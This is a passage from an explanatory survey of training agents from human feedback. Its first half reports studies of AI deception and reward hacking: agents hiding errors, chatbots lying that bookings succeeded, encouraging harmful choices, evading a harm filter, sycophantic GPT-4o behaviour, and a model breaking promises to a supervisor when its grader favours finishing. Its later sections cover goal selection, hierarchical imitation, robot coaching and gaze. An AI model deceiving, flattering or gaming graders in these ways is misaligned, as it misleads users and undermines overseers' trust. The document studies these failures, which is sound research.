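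The criteria also changed as the robot improved. Early in training on folding shorts, the trainer asked whether each fold happened at all, and later whether there were wrinkles and whether the edges lined up. Trainers can raise their standards this way without contradicting their earlier answers. However, the policy still uses a fixed list of criteria, and someone has to decide which scores to request. If the requested combination of scores is too far from anything in the recordings, the robot may be unable to produce it.

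## Agents that learn to please the person judging them

In one of the 2017 experiments with comparisons, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to stop between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, since they saw a flat picture. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this case by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge.

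The evaluators rewarded the hand because they believed it had grasped the object, when it was only positioned to look as if it had. Live praise would have had the same result, because a trainer looking at the same picture would have pressed the key for "good". Watching an agent can reveal an obvious failure, such as the boat going in circles in CoastRunners, but it doesn't help when the behaviour that needs correcting looks right.

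The trainer in the grid example already had the wrong idea before the robot moved, thinking that the left edge connected to the right. Here the agent's own behaviour causes the mistake, and training makes such behaviour more common.

### When hiding an error pays

Suppose an agent is installing software and the installation fails. It can repair the fault, or it can suppress the error message and stop. A working installation is worth 10 to the user, but the time the repair takes reduces that by 4, so repairing is worth 6. A hidden fault is worth −5.

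The judge sees only the log. If the agent repairs a fault, the log shows the fault and the fix, and the judge correctly scores the attempt at 6. If the agent suppresses the error instead, the log is clean. A judge who thinks that 80 percent of clean logs mean a working installation will score a clean log at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. Hiding the error then scores higher than fixing it, so an agent trained with a reward model fitted to this judge's choices will learn to hide errors.

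Even a careful judge can make this mistake. If most installations worked when training began, 80 percent trust in a clean log may have been right at the time. It becomes too high as the agent learns to hide errors, because a clean log is then weaker evidence that the installation worked. Once the judge's trust falls below about 73 percent, fixing errors again scores higher than hiding them.

This example adapts one from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, in which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what preference learning does in general when the judge sees only part of what happened. They assume that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry rule, but compares attempts by G_obs, the return the judge expects after seeing the visible part, instead of by the true return G. With unlimited comparisons, the standard method recovers G_obs up to a constant, so the agent learns to maximise how good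 its behaviour looks to the judge.

The judge can be wrong in two directions. The *overestimation error* E⁺ is the amount by which an attempt looks better than it is, and the *underestimation error* E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse. For a hidden fault in the example, E⁺ is 7 − (−5) = 12. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the agent's policy with the best possible one:

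- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better than the best one, and its average E⁺ is higher.
- *Overjustification*: the policy achieves less than the best one, and its average E⁻ is lower. The agent has paid to make a good impression.

Their theorem covers cases where the visible part depends only on what happened, without random noise. A policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. This is because the first policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so the gap between the two returns is larger for it. That gap equals E⁺ − E⁻ on average, so it can only grow if E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls.

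Overjustification comes from judges who are too suspicious. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and can stop or try a second package that installs successfully 10 percent of the time. A success brings the total to 11 and a visible failure brings it to −4, so trying is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 on average, and the agent should stop. But stopping leaves a short log, and the judge is 90 percent sure that a short log hides a failure worth −5, so the judge scores stopping at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the judge would see that failure instead of suspecting a hidden one.

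The theorem describes what kind of failure results when the policy that looks best to the judge isn't the best one. How often that happens depends on the task and the judge.

### Persuasive answers

People who judge a language model's answers often see too little to judge them well, because checking an answer can take much longer than reading it. Companies train these models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which applies the loop of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning to written answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

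The models either wrote short programs or answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Forty-five people, most of them experienced readers or programming students, then judged whether the output was correct. They had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. After RLHF, the share of outputs they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. In one of the two versions of the story task, people accepted 41 percent of the wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterwards. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The story models had learned to invent supporting quotations, and the programming models wrote code that passed simple tests but was harder to read.

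These figures became well known, but a later re-examination cast considerable doubt on them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the code and found that the reward model for the story task never received the story. It received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained received a story cut to about a tenth of its length, and in 86 to 88 percent of cases the remaining text didn't contain the answer.

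Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story task with a newer model, gave both the model and its judge the full text, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They then removed the text again but kept the other changes. The model learned to do little better than guess, but this time its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the older model or its prompting caused some of the original problem.

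They did not repeat the human study and inspected only the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short. The original experiment is still informative about an extreme case, in which the reward can't depend on the truth at all, but it is poor evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading.

### A taste for agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes even when this conflicts with the facts or with good judgement. It can arise because people reward answers by mistake or because they enjoy them. Someone who approves an answer because they were fooled by an invented quotation would withdraw that approval on learning the facts. But a person who has written an angry letter may prefer to hear that the anger is justified, even after reading a fair account of the other side.

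The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The GPT‑4o update added a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably added to the sycophancy. In some cases the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made it worse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy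 in GPT‑4o*, said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release didn't catch the problem. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI measures such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people use the product, so users who like being agreed with raise the model's score in the trial, just as they do in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because users had responded well.

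The account doesn't give separate results for each change, so we don't know how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem. It is still strong evidence that a tendency to agree with users can get through a large company's training and testing, since the company had every reason to avoid this conclusion.

Even a slight taste can have a large effect, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula for what RLHF aims at:

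π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)).

Here x is the user's message, y an answer, π_base the model before training, r the learned reward and β the strength of the training. The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the untrained model agrees with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time, and the reward model scores each agreeing answer 1 point above each correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(β), so the model agrees 54 percent of the time at β = 1 and 76 percent at β = 2.

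If corrections score higher, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. If the untrained model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. Under strong training, a few flattering answers with very high scores can outweigh a higher average score for corrections. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models commonly scored agreement higher, and this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

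### Training on users' ratings

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated a chatbot that learns only from its users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with small, safety-trained models and used other language models to play the users. Two of their settings distinguish errors from matters of taste well.

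In the first, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the second, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. Unlike the user in the first example, these users weren't misinformed about the answer they were rating.

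Few real people would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. Even when that share was 2 percent, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Paid evaluators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

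The researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment can't show how many real users would. The later GPT-4o update supports the weaker claim that real ratings can push a model towards agreement. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues showed this for feedback from paid evaluators.

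### Remedies for errors and for tastes

**Showing the judge more** is the most direct remedy for errors. The white lines gave the robot's evaluators the depth they were missing, and the reward model in the story task did much better when it had the text. It isn't always possible to show the judge everything, so Lang and colleagues tried to model what the judge can see and believes, and to correct the learned reward accordingly. In four small simulated cases where the standard method chose the wrong policy, the correction led to the right policy three times, though one of those was partly luck.

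The correction is limited in the remaining case, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent first switched off error messages. The judge's choices then reveal only the average value of the two behaviors, and more comparisons cannot separate them. The method also requires the judge's beliefs as an input, which the researchers could specify for a simulated judge but would have to estimate for a person.

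**Helping the judge check** the agent's work has less evidence to support it. The programming students in Wen and colleagues' study could write their own tests and run each program, but they misjudged 46 percent of the programs the model wrote after RLHF, up from 31 percent before it. An automatic detector that examined the model's internal activity performed at chance on errors that arose through RLHF, although in earlier work it had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model trained to write it on a secret cue. Lang and colleagues suggest letting judges question the agent about what it did, but this requires a way to get truthful answers from an agent that may have learned to look good.

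**Judging after the consequences are known** means the judge doesn't have to predict them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping chatbots with a language model simulating the customer, who couldn't see the products' features and had to rely on the chatbot. The researchers scored each outcome from −1 to 1, with −1 for buying a product that lacked what the customer needed and 0 for buying nothing.

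When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two televisions had it, although neither did. When customers learned something about how the purchase had turned out before rating the conversation, both satisfaction and value rose, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

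The outcomes were simulated too. A language model predicted them without seeing what the chatbot had told the customer, so the chatbot gained nothing by making things sound better than they were. Liang and colleagues also report that real participants in an online study made better choices with the chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied with it. Hindsight can even correct a person's taste for pleasant advice, if they come to regret the advice. But while a shopper quickly finds out whether a television has the right resolution, the effects of encouraging someone's anger may take months to appear and are much harder to simulate. OpenAI's plan after the GPT-4o update to give more weight to long-term satisfaction faces the same difficulty.

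**Mixing in other signals** is the main remedy for agents that cater to a judge's tastes, since those tastes persist even when the judge knows the facts. OpenAI's account suggests that this works as long as the other signals are strong enough. It was less reliable in simulations by Williams and colleagues, who added general safety data to every round of training. Even when this made up 75 percent of the data, the therapy chatbot stayed nearly as harmful, but its scores on safety tests improved, which could give its developers false confidence.

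They also had a second model remove conversations it considered harmful from the training data. This often helped, but the booking chatbot got around the filter by learning to talk people out of travelling instead of lying about bookings. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The second model was also a judge, and it missed this kind of harm.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep training from making them more common. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would keep agreement at 30 percent but not lower it. Someone also has to work out when the user is wrong, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

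### When the judge is right

Even if a judge makes no errors and isn't swayed by flattery, an agent can learn to do whatever the judge rewards instead of what its developers want. As long as the judge rewards what the developers want, this agent behaves exactly like one that learned to do what they want. The difference appears only when the judge changes or leaves.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in language models. The judge here is a *grader*, a program that scores a model's answers during training. *Reward-seeking* means that the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a message asked a model for a random odd number but also contained a stray note saying that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

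Such notes make an unreliable test, because capable models may recognise them as a test and change their answers. The researchers instead trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while users prefer double ones, and the other copy's stated the reverse. None of the documents described how an AI system behaves. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly likes, the difference between them measures reward-seeking. The documents need to give users the opposite preference, because a model that had read only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

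They applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training.

A second test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the opposite. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

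| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model kept its promise most reliably when it had read that its developers' leaders cared more about finishing the task. It would have earned an excellent score on an honesty test, but would have lost that score if the grader's supposed wishes had changed. A second task, in which the model faced pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

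Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives were better known. A model that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests followed the grader's supposed preference for one coding style by a gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model showed a smaller rise, from 2 to 15. The method was less accurate for a model deliberately trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tasks.

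The trend comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and training on invented documents may change a model in other ways. The figures also don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. But safety training also uses graders, and the researchers warn that correcting a reward-seeking model may only teach it what the graders check. They recommend testing for reward-seeking at several points during training. A rising gap could be an early sign that the grader rewards something its developers didn't intend.

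## Letting a person choose the goals

Trainers can only praise, criticise or compare what an agent has already done, but they can choose its next goal before it acts. Choosing a goal doesn't require them to be able to play the game. Someone who has never used a joystick can see that the avatar in Montezuma's Revenge needs the key before it can open the door.

### One policy for goals and one for movements

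Most agents that take goals from a person have two levels. An upper policy picks a goal, and a lower policy acts until it reaches the goal or stops trying. The upper policy then picks again. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of leaving a building. The upper policy picks "go to the elevator", then "take the elevator down", then "walk out", while the lower policy handles the walking and the buttons. In symbols, the upper policy μ(s) gives a goal g, the lower policy π_g(s) gives an action, and a stopping rule β_g(s) is true when the agent should stop pursuing g.

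For the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, Le and colleagues chose four goals: reach the foot of the right-hand ladder, get the key, return to the ladder, and open the door. Completing them takes more than 200 joystick actions, but a trainer supplies only four goals to label a full attempt. Four choices among four goals contain 8 bits of information, while 200 choices among eight possible actions contain 600. The agent has to get the missing information from extra labels or from trial and error.

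### Labelling actions only where the agent needs them

Le and colleagues' *hierarchical guidance* uses goal labels to decide where action labels are worth the trainer's time. When the trainer can also label actions, it works like this:

1. The agent attempts the whole task and picks its own goals.
2. The trainer checks whether it succeeded. If it did, the trainer does nothing more.
3. If it failed, the trainer gives the right goal for each moment at which the agent picked one.
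4. The trainer goes through the attempt from the start, for as long as the agent's goals were right, and checks whether it reached each one. At the first goal it missed, the trainer labels the right action for every step of that stretch and stops.
5. The program retrains both levels on all the labels so far.

If the agent reached a goal, the trainer doesn't correct the movements it used to get there, even if they were clumsy. The trainer also skips everything after the agent chooses a wrong goal, because a better choice would have kept the agent out of that situation.

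Suppose each of the four goals takes 50 actions, and every check or label takes the trainer one unit of effort. The agent reaches the first two goals and fails at the third. With hierarchical guidance, the trainer checks the whole attempt, labels the four goals, checks three of them and labels the 50 actions for the third, for a total of 58 units. With ordinary DAgger, the trainer would check the attempt and label all 200 actions, for a total of 201. If the agent had picked a wrong goal at the start, hierarchical guidance would have taken only 5 units.

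Le and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the expert's total effort, assuming that the agent can represent the expert's policy exactly. The saving over ordinary DAgger is largest when the number of goals and the number of actions per goal are both much smaller than the number of actions in the task. Leaving aside the check of each attempt that both methods need, the limit is 30 percent of DAgger's for a task of 100 actions divided into ten goals of ten actions each, and 3 percent for a task of 10,000 actions divided into 100 goals of 100.

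They tested the method in mazes of 16 rooms with lava between them, where the goals were the four neighbouring rooms and the target. The agent's success rate in new mazes approached 100 percent in fewer than 1,000 attempts, with a fraction of the action labels that ordinary DAgger used. Most of these labels came early, because once the agent could cross a room, the trainer mainly had to correct its choice of room.

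The trainer was a program that had computed the best route through each maze, so the experiment measured the number of labels, not the time a person would need to provide them. Choosing the next room may take a person longer than choosing the next step because it requires planning a route.

### Learning the movements by trial and error

When nobody can label the actions, the agent can learn to reach each goal through reinforcement learning. Each goal gets its own reward function, for example +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for ending the attempt without reaching it, and a small penalty for every step. In the ladder room, the agent earns its first reward at the foot of the ladder instead of at the key.

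Goal labels also determine which experience the lower policies learn from. If the agent picks a goal that the trainer wouldn't have picked, the program discards the agent's experience from that point on. Otherwise the avatar could practise walking to the door without a key thousands of times, filling its memory with situations it should never be in.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Le and colleagues compared this method with a two-level agent that also had to learn by trial and error which goal to pick. That agent never learned to get the key reliably, even when they cut its task to the first two goals. With goal labels, 81 of 100 runs learned the first three skills within 4 million frames. Almost half of the runs didn't finish learning the fourth skill, opening the door, which takes the most steps.

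Labeling would have been a heavy burden for a live trainer. Each failed attempt needed a new set of labels, and six of the 100 runs used more than 20,000 labels. Because the four goals always come in the same order, a person could write down the order once and a program could then supply the labels.

The agent also needs a way to detect when it has reached a goal. Le and colleagues drew a small rectangle around each landmark and counted the goal as reached when at least 30 percent of the pixels inside it changed. This test is a small hand-written reward function, and it can go wrong in the same way as the score in CoastRunners.

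### A list of names without meanings

In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) ask even less of the trainer. A *policy sketch* is an ordered list of subtask names, such as "get wood, get iron, use workbench, get gold". The program has no definitions of the names and no detectors for the subtasks, and it receives a reward only when it completes the whole task.

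The names get their meaning from being shared across tasks. Making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood", and both tasks use the same lower policy for that name. The agent earns a reward only when it has made planks in one task or sticks in the other, and collecting wood is the behaviour that helps with both. Each lower policy can choose an ordinary action or "stop", which switches control to the policy for the next name on the list.

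The learning rule is a version of the actor-critic method that COACH also builds on:

θ_b ← θ_b + α [q − c_τ(s)] ∇ ln π_b(a | s).

Here θ_b are the adjustable numbers in the policy for name b, q is the return following the action, and c_τ(s) is the return predicted by the critic for task τ. The tasks share one policy per name, but each task has its own critic because collecting wood may lead to a higher return in one task than in another. Training starts with the tasks that have the shortest sketches, since an agent that acts at random almost never completes a sketch of four or five names.

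In a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, agents with sketches completed 89 percent of their tasks, compared with 44 to 49 percent for three other methods. Andreas and colleagues also held back two tasks from training, each with four subtasks. The agent completed these 77 percent of the time when given only their sketches, without further training. A single network that received the whole sketch as input completed them 1 percent of the time, because it had learned its training tasks as wholes and couldn't recombine their parts.

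Andreas and colleagues argue that non-experts can easily write sketches. This seems right for lists like the one above, but the researchers wrote the sketches themselves. A sketch also fixes the order of the steps in advance, whatever the agent finds on the way. In a maze task, for instance, the sketch gave a route that worked but wasn't always the shortest.

### Asking which state is closer

Naming the right goal requires a list of goals to choose from. Zhang and colleagues point out that people could compare the outcomes of subtasks instead. Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), described in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023), uses such comparisons to decide where the agent should explore. People see two states that the agent has already reached and pick the one closer to the target. The designers supply the target itself as a state, such as a kitchen with the microwave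 open.

The program fits an estimated distance d(s) to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in reward learning from comparisons, but with −d(s) as the score of a state. It then picks a state to explore from, with a probability proportional to exp(−αd(s)). The number α sets how far the program trusts the estimates. Suppose the agent has reached only three states:

| α | State at distance 1 | State at distance 2 | State at distance 4 |
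|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | about 0.01% |

The agent uses its current policy to travel to the chosen state, acts at random for a while, and adds the new states it finds to the collection. Later comparisons include these states, so the explored area grows towards the target.

The policy learns from the agent's own attempts by *hindsight relabelling*. If an agent sets out for the key and ends up at the ladder, it has failed to get the key but has recorded a way to reach the ladder. For each moment t in an attempt, the program takes a state that the agent reached h steps later and pretends that it was the goal all along. It then trains the policy to repeat the recorded action, by raising

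ln π(aₜ | sₜ, goal = sₜ₊ₕ).

### Why wrong answers cost time

People's answers don't appear in this last formula. If someone calls the wrong state closer, the agent explores in the wrong place, but its recordings still correctly show how it got there. The answers don't affect the target either. When the agent eventually reaches the target, it learns the way there like any other route.

With a reward model, the same mistake would change the task. In one test, Torne and colleagues added a lot of noise to simulated answers in a building with four rooms. The estimated distance then had three low points, only one of them at the target. An agent rewarded for a low estimated distance could have settled at any of them. HuGE explored around all three and learned to reach each one. It also succeeded when the researchers stopped updating the distance estimates before it had found the last room, though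 it needed more time.

Errors that should only slow the agent down can, in practice, keep it from ever reaching the target. With α at 1, if the estimated distance of a useful state is 5 too high, the agent will explore from it less than 1 percent as often as it should. Random exploration can make up for that in a building with four rooms, but it might not in a large environment, and an agent that never reaches the target has no recordings to learn from. Torne and colleagues tested only random errors, not mistakes that a person keeps repeating.

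The simulated experiments are more extensive than those with people and robots:

| Who answered | Task | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula | Six simulated tasks, including mazes and stacking blocks | Varied | About as good as always exploring from the best state |
| 109 people in 13 countries | A simulated robot opening three things in a kitchen | 2,678 | Better than with the formula's answers |
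| One person | A real robot arm picking up and placing objects | About 130 | Learned in 20 to 30 hours |
| One person | A real robot arm drawing the letter U | 150 | Learned in about 6 hours |

Only the experiments with a formula compared HuGE with other methods. HuGE did better than a program that learned a reward function from comparisons. It also needed 40 to 59 percent fewer answers than a method in which the agent went to the state the person had picked, because HuGE's distance estimates carry over to states that nobody has compared.

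The kitchen experiment is good evidence that the questions are easy. The participants, who were acquaintances of the researchers and their collaborators, took less than two minutes on average to answer 30 questions. The researchers report that this crowd did better than a group of four people, and suggest that a variety of annotators does no harm. But the crowd also gave 60 percent more answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the extra answers.

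Both robots started from five imperfect demonstrations, which were used to train the policy and the distance estimates before anyone answered a question. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can work on a real robot after this rough start, but not that a robot could learn from comparisons alone in a reasonable time.

### Telling a robot the next step in words

People can now give robots goals in ordinary language. A *vision-language-action policy*, or VLA, is a robot policy that is built on a pretrained vision and language model and turns camera images and an instruction into movements. These policies handle short commands such as "pick up the cup" fairly well. For a longer job such as cleaning a kitchen, an upper level can give the policy one short step at a time. Much of the published work on people supplying these steps comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in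 San Francisco.

In *Hi Robot*, by Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), an upper model chose a new step every second, or whenever the user spoke, and a lower policy carried it out. To find out which level caused the robots' failures, they also had an expert type the steps, on tasks such as clearing a table and making a sandwich. The lower policy then made almost no errors, so most failures came from choosing the wrong step rather than from clumsy movements. When the general-purpose model GPT-4o chose the steps, it often lost track of what the robot was doing, and once gave the command "pick up bermuda triangle".

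*Hi Robot* used invented user requests to train its upper model, rather than having people talk to it. The researchers cut recorded demonstrations into one- to three-second pieces, labelled each piece, and had another model invent a request that could have led to it. For a piece labelled "pick up one piece of lettuce", the request might be "Can you add some lettuce for me?" When trained without these requests, the robot ignored comments like "this is not trash".

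*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) added live supervision. Experts guided a mobile robot through household jobs by choosing one short command after another, and the robot's already trained lower policy carried them out. Each training example paired what the robot's cameras showed with the command the expert chose. Training on these pairs is behavioural cloning of goals instead of movements. It also has some of the advantage of DAgger, because the situations come from the robot's own behaviour, including its mistakes.

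These examples made up only about 11 percent of the data on choosing steps for mobile robots, but performance was clearly worse when Black and colleagues left them out. The complete model also did better than an expert who named the steps live. The researchers don't explain why, but perhaps the model phrased its commands more like the training data, or switched to the next step at a better moment.

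A version that had learned to name steps but didn't name any while working came second, and a version that had never learned to name them did much worse. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training with step labels, which changes how the network interprets a scene, and the rest comes from naming steps while the robot works. The tests used four household tasks, with ten attempts each, in mock homes that the robot hadn't seen before. The comparison removed the spoken commands without replacing them with other data, so it shows that the commands helped, but not that they helped more than the same amount of ordinary labelling would have.

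Physical Intelligence next taught its robot new tasks by talking to it. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person can coach the robot through an unfamiliar task, and how the recorded commands are then used to train an upper policy to give the commands itself. In the company's announcement of *π0.7* (2026), the example is cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. Given a single instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when someone talked it through each step. After several coached attempts and further training of the upper policy, the robot could do the task without the coach, and nobody had to demonstrate any movements.

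The robot had already learned most of the movements, though. Its training data contained two recordings of robots closing an air fryer and many recordings of other kitchen tasks. Coaching taught it which skills to use and in what order.

Researchers have also started to replace the human coach. In *CoachSI* (2026), a vision-language model checks the cameras at regular intervals and picks the first unfinished step on a list. The robot then trains on its coached attempts until it can work from the overall instruction alone. How well this works depends on the coach. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), robots scored 0.17 on one set of tasks when they received only the overall goal, 0.41 with ideal step labels and 0.38 when Anthropic's Fable 5 model supplied the steps. On a second, harder set, ideal labels raised the score from 0.08 to 0.14, but labels from Fable 5 hardly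 raised it.

### When choosing the goal isn't enough

A correct goal doesn't help if the agent can't reach it. The *π0.5* robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and rewording the command wouldn't have taught it to grip them. Trainers can divide a hard goal into easier ones, as Le and colleagues suggest for the door in Montezuma's Revenge, but only if they know what is hard for the agent. The expert in *Hi Robot* knew this and typed the commands that seemed most likely to work, but a first-time user wouldn't know it. The upper model in *Hi Robot* also doesn't learn whether its commands succeed, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation.

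The two levels can also fail to coordinate. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a robot, trained partly on recordings of people, that had to put spice bottles on a tray. When only the upper level had learned from these recordings, the lower level responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by picking up bottles that were already on the tray. When only the lower level had learned from them, the upper level kept repeating the command long after the robot had picked up the bottle, so the robot made no progress. A person watching would notice either mistake within seconds, but following a list of steps written in advance wouldn't correct it.

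Sometimes the goal a trainer wants isn't available. In the maze with 16 rooms, the trainer could name a neighbouring room but not a safe spot within a room. A policy sketch can only use names that the agent has already practised. People can say anything to a VLA, but *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) notes that the language in robot training data is much narrower and more repetitive than the way people normally talk. A person speaking to a robot also can't see which goals are missing, as they could with a menu, so the robot may act on an instruction it hasn't understood. People also leave things out when they speak, so *EDITH* (2026) combines spoken instructions with the user's gaze.

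HuGE needs no vocabulary, but people may misjudge which state is closer to the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an avatar beside the locked door without the key may look closer to opening it than an avatar holding the key across the room. The second is actually closer. Many people would make the same mistake, so collecting more answers wouldn't remove it. Participants in the kitchen experiment were less likely to make such mistakes because their instructions listed the three steps in order and included a video of the robot succeeding.

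Finally, a goal doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the avatar has to get back past the obstacles after picking up the key. It could instead die on purpose, since the game would return it to the start with a new life. Le and colleagues prevented this by giving the agent only one life per attempt. They knew the game well enough to foresee the shortcut, but a trainer who only picks goals from a list might not foresee it.

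For robots, the missing details are often physical. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. In *π0.7*, a second model turns the command into pictures of what the robot's cameras should see once the step is complete, including the position of the gripper. The robot also learns from recordings labeled for speed, quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and mistakes, so a user can ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. People supplied the quality and mistake labels, so this approach adds evaluative feedback to goal selection.

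The pictures fill in details the person left out, based on what usually happens in the training data. This works if the person wants the usual thing, but someone who wants the fridge opened slowly, because there are eggs in the door, still has to say so.

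## Using where a person looks during a demonstration

Someone stating a goal aloud leaves out the eggs in the fridge door, but would probably glance at them when opening the fridge by hand. A learning program can use such glances to work out which parts of the scene mattered. These glances are unplanned, whereas users in *Gaze2Act* (2026) look at an object on purpose to point it out to the robot.

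### Why eye movements are informative

Human vision is sharp only in the central one or two degrees, about the width of a finger at arm's length. In *AGIL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) recorded people playing Atari games on a screen 44.6 degrees wide and 28.5 degrees high. At any moment the players saw only about 0.25% of the screen sharply, so they had to keep moving their eyes to whatever they needed to see next.

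Gaze can also explain an action. In the game Seaquest, a player may steer a submarine towards one of two enemies that look identical. Before the submarine moves, the picture doesn't show which one the player is targeting, but the player's gaze usually does.

People also tend to look at a target before their hand reaches it. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, measured this while people cleared a table by remotely controlling a two-armed robot. Their gaze settled near the next object a median of 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed on it, though the reach itself took up part of that time. Their gaze settled near the spot where they would put the object down 0.9 seconds before the gripper opened.

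An eye tracker supplies points, which programs usually turn into a *heatmap*. A pixel at distance d from the gaze point gets the value exp(−d²/2σ²), which is 61 percent of the peak at distance σ and 14 percent at 2σ. In AGIL, σ was one degree, more than the tracker's average error of 0.44 degrees. Dividing each value by the total makes the values sum to 1, so the heatmap can serve as a probability distribution over the image.

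### Four ways to use a heatmap

| Method | What it does with the gaze | Does the agent need gaze when it works alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra input | Gives the policy the heatmap along with the image | Yes |
| Mask, blur or crop | Keeps full detail only where the person looked | Yes |
| Training loss | Trains the policy to attend to the same places | No |
| Drawn mark | Puts a crosshair on the image at the gaze point | Yes |

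Nobody is looking at the screen when the agent works alone, so three of these methods usually need a second network that predicts where a person would look.

AGIL used predicted gaze to mask the game image. One network learned to predict gaze from the screen, and 15 minutes of play was enough to train it in most games. A second network learned to predict the player's move from the full image and a copy multiplied by the predicted gaze heatmap. AGIL scored higher than plain behavioural cloning in all eight games. Scores rose from 252 to 789 in Seaquest, but only from 29.6 to 30.6 in Freeway, where cloning was already close to the maximum.

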